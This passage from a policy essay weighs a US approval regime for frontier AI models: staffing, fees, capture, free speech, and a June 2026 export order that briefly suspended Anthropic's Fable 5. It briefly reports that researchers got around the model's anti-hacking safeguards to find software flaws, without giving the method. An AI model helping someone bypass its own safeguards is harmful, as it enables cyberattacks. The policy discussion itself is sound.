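Thirty-three reviewers would be enough only if applications arrived evenly. If they arrive at random, eight or more will arrive in about one four-week period in ten, or roughly once a year, and the regulator would then need at least 48 reviewers at once. Competitors also tend to release models close together, which makes the peaks higher. The regulator could employ about 50 reviewers, or employ fewer and borrow some from licensed evaluators when it is busy.

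The regulator would also need inspectors, lawyers, security staff and people to watch released models, so 120 employees is a reasonable guess. If each costs $400,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the total is $48 million a year before any spending on secure computers.

The American testing centre, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, has far less money than its British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. IFP, a think tank, gives its operating budget as $15 million. Either sum would pay for fewer than 40 people at the cost assumed above. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards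 and Innovation*. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Money alone won't fill the jobs. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Ordinary US federal pay is capped just below $200,000, and a good researcher can earn several times that at a frontier company. Khan notes that special hiring rules, like those Congress gave the office that subsidises American chip factories, let an agency recruit faster but don't close the pay gap. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis recommends scholarships in return for government service, and careers stable enough that people don't treat the job as a step towards one at a frontier company.

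With so few developers, the government could reasonably do most of the testing itself. Khan argues that private assessors are useful mainly when an agency has too many assessments to handle, and that building a private industry from nothing may be slower. Private evaluators would still make sense for peaks in workload.

Fees from developers could pay for all of this. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992. They now pay more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, and fees fund most of the agency's work on drugs. If an annual budget of $100 million were split evenly among 20 frontier models, the fee would be $5 million per model, which is less than 1% of what Model A's developer spent on chips.

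An agency funded by fees may start to treat the companies it regulates as customers. The FDA negotiates its review targets with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. An AI law should set the fee by formula, charge it whether or not the model is approved, and give the agency some tax money so that a boycott or a year of low fee income can't close it. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis would go further and bar industry money from the work of defining what counts as safe. It compares industry funding to the credit-rating system before 2008, in which companies issuing bonds paid for their own ratings.

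### How companies can capture the regulator

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, can happen without bribes. An AI regulator has to hire people who have worked at frontier companies, because few others know how to test the models, and many of these hires will want to go back. A reviewer who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with its models.

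A two-year ban on returning to industry would reduce that temptation, but it would also put off many good applicants. A better rule might bar reviewers for one year from joining a company whose model they reviewed, with pay during that year if they can't find other work.

Khan worries more about who writes the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government centre develop ways to measure AI's progress in improving itself, with the companies' help and partly using their own measurements. If the companies persuade the centre to use a test that models pass only when they can run an entire laboratory alone, the warning will come very late, however strict the law is. Khan accepts that the centre needs industry expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over the text.

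Appeals can also make a regulator lenient. If only developers can appeal, officials risk a lawsuit when they refuse a model but not when they approve a bad one. A reviewer who wrote a dissent should therefore be able to ask an expert panel to review an approval before it takes effect. The panel should have no more than two weeks, so that the reviewer's request doesn't become a veto.

Governing boards also need oversight. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, must have more public members than industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis reports a concern that the public members' own interests can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Yearly disclosure of those interests would help to detect such changes.

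### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The opposite danger is that a government uses its power over models to reward friends and punish opponents. A dispute in June 2026 showed that this is hard to rule out when officials act without a settled procedure.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. The government had tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply,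 according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the method could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the method had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

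Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

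There is evidence that politics played a part. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills.

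But the security concern was genuine. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers later that month, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic soon after the company improved its safeguards. Mixed motives seem most likely. Outsiders can't say much more, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence when it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and hadn't needed the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application goes through.

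The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

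Ten days before the letter, President Trump's executive order on AI had ruled out any mandatory licence for AI models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, fairly described the result of the June decision as an informal licensing regime. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience has to seek the government's agreement before release, but no published rule sets out what the government will accept, how long it will take to answer or where the developer can appeal.

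### Protections and what they cost in speed

The same few protections help against both a captured regulator and a vindictive government. The times in the table are proposals.

| Protection | What it makes harder | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, published without secrets | Decisions that officials couldn't defend in public | A day in an emergency, otherwise about a week |
| A short list of legal grounds | Punishing a company for its politics | None for a listed danger, but a new kind of danger may need a new law |
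| The same test for comparable models | Singling out one company | A few days |
| Fixed terms for senior officials | Dismissing someone for an unwelcome decision | None, though a bad official stays longer |
| Appeal to an expert panel | Technical mistakes | Two to four weeks |
| Court review | Unlawful decisions | Days for an emergency ruling, months for a full one |

With these protections, the government could still have restricted Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic would have received the evidence with the order. Over the weekend, government testers could have tried Amazon's method on GPT-5.5 and other public models. If those models found the same flaws, the regulator would have had to restrict all of them or explain what made Fable 5 different. This comparison is probably the best defence against favouritism, because an official can always find some fault in a disliked company's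 model.

A list of grounds has to be narrow enough to keep a regulator from acting on a grudge, but it also has to cover dangers that nobody foresaw. One solution is to add an emergency ground for unlisted catastrophic dangers that expires after 30 days unless Congress or a court extends it.

Fixed terms would give directors of the American testing centre some protection from political pressure. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. By late June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, was asking the White House about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results. But American courts have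 increasingly limited Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing officials, even those with fixed terms. The law itself should therefore require the centre to publish its results, so that a new director can't cancel that duty.

Court review is the strongest protection but usually the slowest. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), and an appeals court scheduled oral argument for 19 May (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). Ordinary litigation would have been too slow to help against the June order, which lasted 18 days. A suspension therefore needs quick confirmation by a judge, as suggested earlier for the FRONTIER Act. A developer appealing against a refusal can wait longer, because it isn't losing existing customers.

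### Lost benefits

Some people oppose approval altogether, even with good procedures. Their strongest argument is that delay also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, an early beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it. It cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials, like outside reviewers, get more blame for harm than for delay, so an AI regulator would tend to be too cautious.

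The article is less convincing when it compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. Most of those years are spent on research and trials rather than on the FDA's review. A review of an AI model could take one or two months, and part of it could happen during training. People can also keep using the previous model while they wait. If every new model comes out 30 days late, users are always a month behind, but the delay doesn't grow with each model unless the developer needs the income or experience from one release to build the next.

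A month's delay can still matter a great deal if the new model can design a vaccine during an epidemic. In such a case, the regulator should be able to release the model early to a few hospitals or laboratories. It should also publish an estimate of the harm caused by each late decision, so that officials have to answer for delays.

### Large companies and the dispute between Sacks and Amodei

Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and survive a delay, while a start-up may run out of money. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a smaller company tries to join the frontier.

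A high threshold solves most of this problem for companies that build products on existing models, since they would never have to apply. It does less for a new company training its first frontier model. A $5 million fee is small next to $500 million of chips, but three months without income could hurt the company. The regulator could charge new entrants less and review their applications first.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for this reason, calling its approach a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. When Amodei published his plan for legislation in November 2026, Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges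 Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception from others outside Anthropic as well.

Sacks is right to be suspicious when a leading company proposes the rules for its own industry, but the details of Anthropic's proposals don't fit his theory very well. The exemptions protect most start-ups, and the power to block a release would apply to Anthropic sooner than to almost anyone else. The October draft bill is better evidence of self-interest, because the company seems to have protected itself by giving the government weak powers. In June, Sacks defended an order that took a released model off the market without published criteria, so he can hardly object to the government having such a power at all. A law with fixed grounds and an appeal would leave less room for the favouritism he warns about.

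### Foreign competitors

American companies also fear that approval will let China catch up. President Trump dropped a plan for a 90-day review period after industry leaders made this argument, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, and the June executive order set a period of up to 30 days. The worry is reasonable for reviews that stop a company from building its next model, but weaker for a review before public release, because the developer can continue its research in the meantime. The security conditions attached to an approval would also make it harder for China to catch up by stealing American technology.

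Unpredictable decisions also harm competitiveness. When foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Foreign hospitals and banks can plan around a 60-day review, but not around a letter that arrives on a Friday evening.

### Free speech

The free-speech objection applies mainly in the United States, where courts presume that a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it, is unconstitutional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech closely resembles a prior restraint. In a related case in 1999, a federal appeals panel held that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened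 its rules before the court could rule again.

Supporters can reply that a regulator would judge what a model enables people to do, such as attack a power station, and not the opinions it expresses. How far this reply succeeds depends on which precedent a court follows. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove that the ban was allowed. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit system for park events that didn't meet those requirements, because the permits didn't depend on what people planned to say. The city still needed clear standards, and applicants needed access to a court.

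If judges treated Model A like a film, Congress would have to make the government prove the danger instead of leaving the burden of proof on the developer. If they treated it like an event in a park, most of the approval system could stand. A law that covers only weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control would have a much better chance in court than one that also covers misinformation or political bias. Congress should also write the security rules so that they stay in force if a court strikes down the release decision, since requiring developers to protect the weights from theft doesn't restrict anyone's speech.
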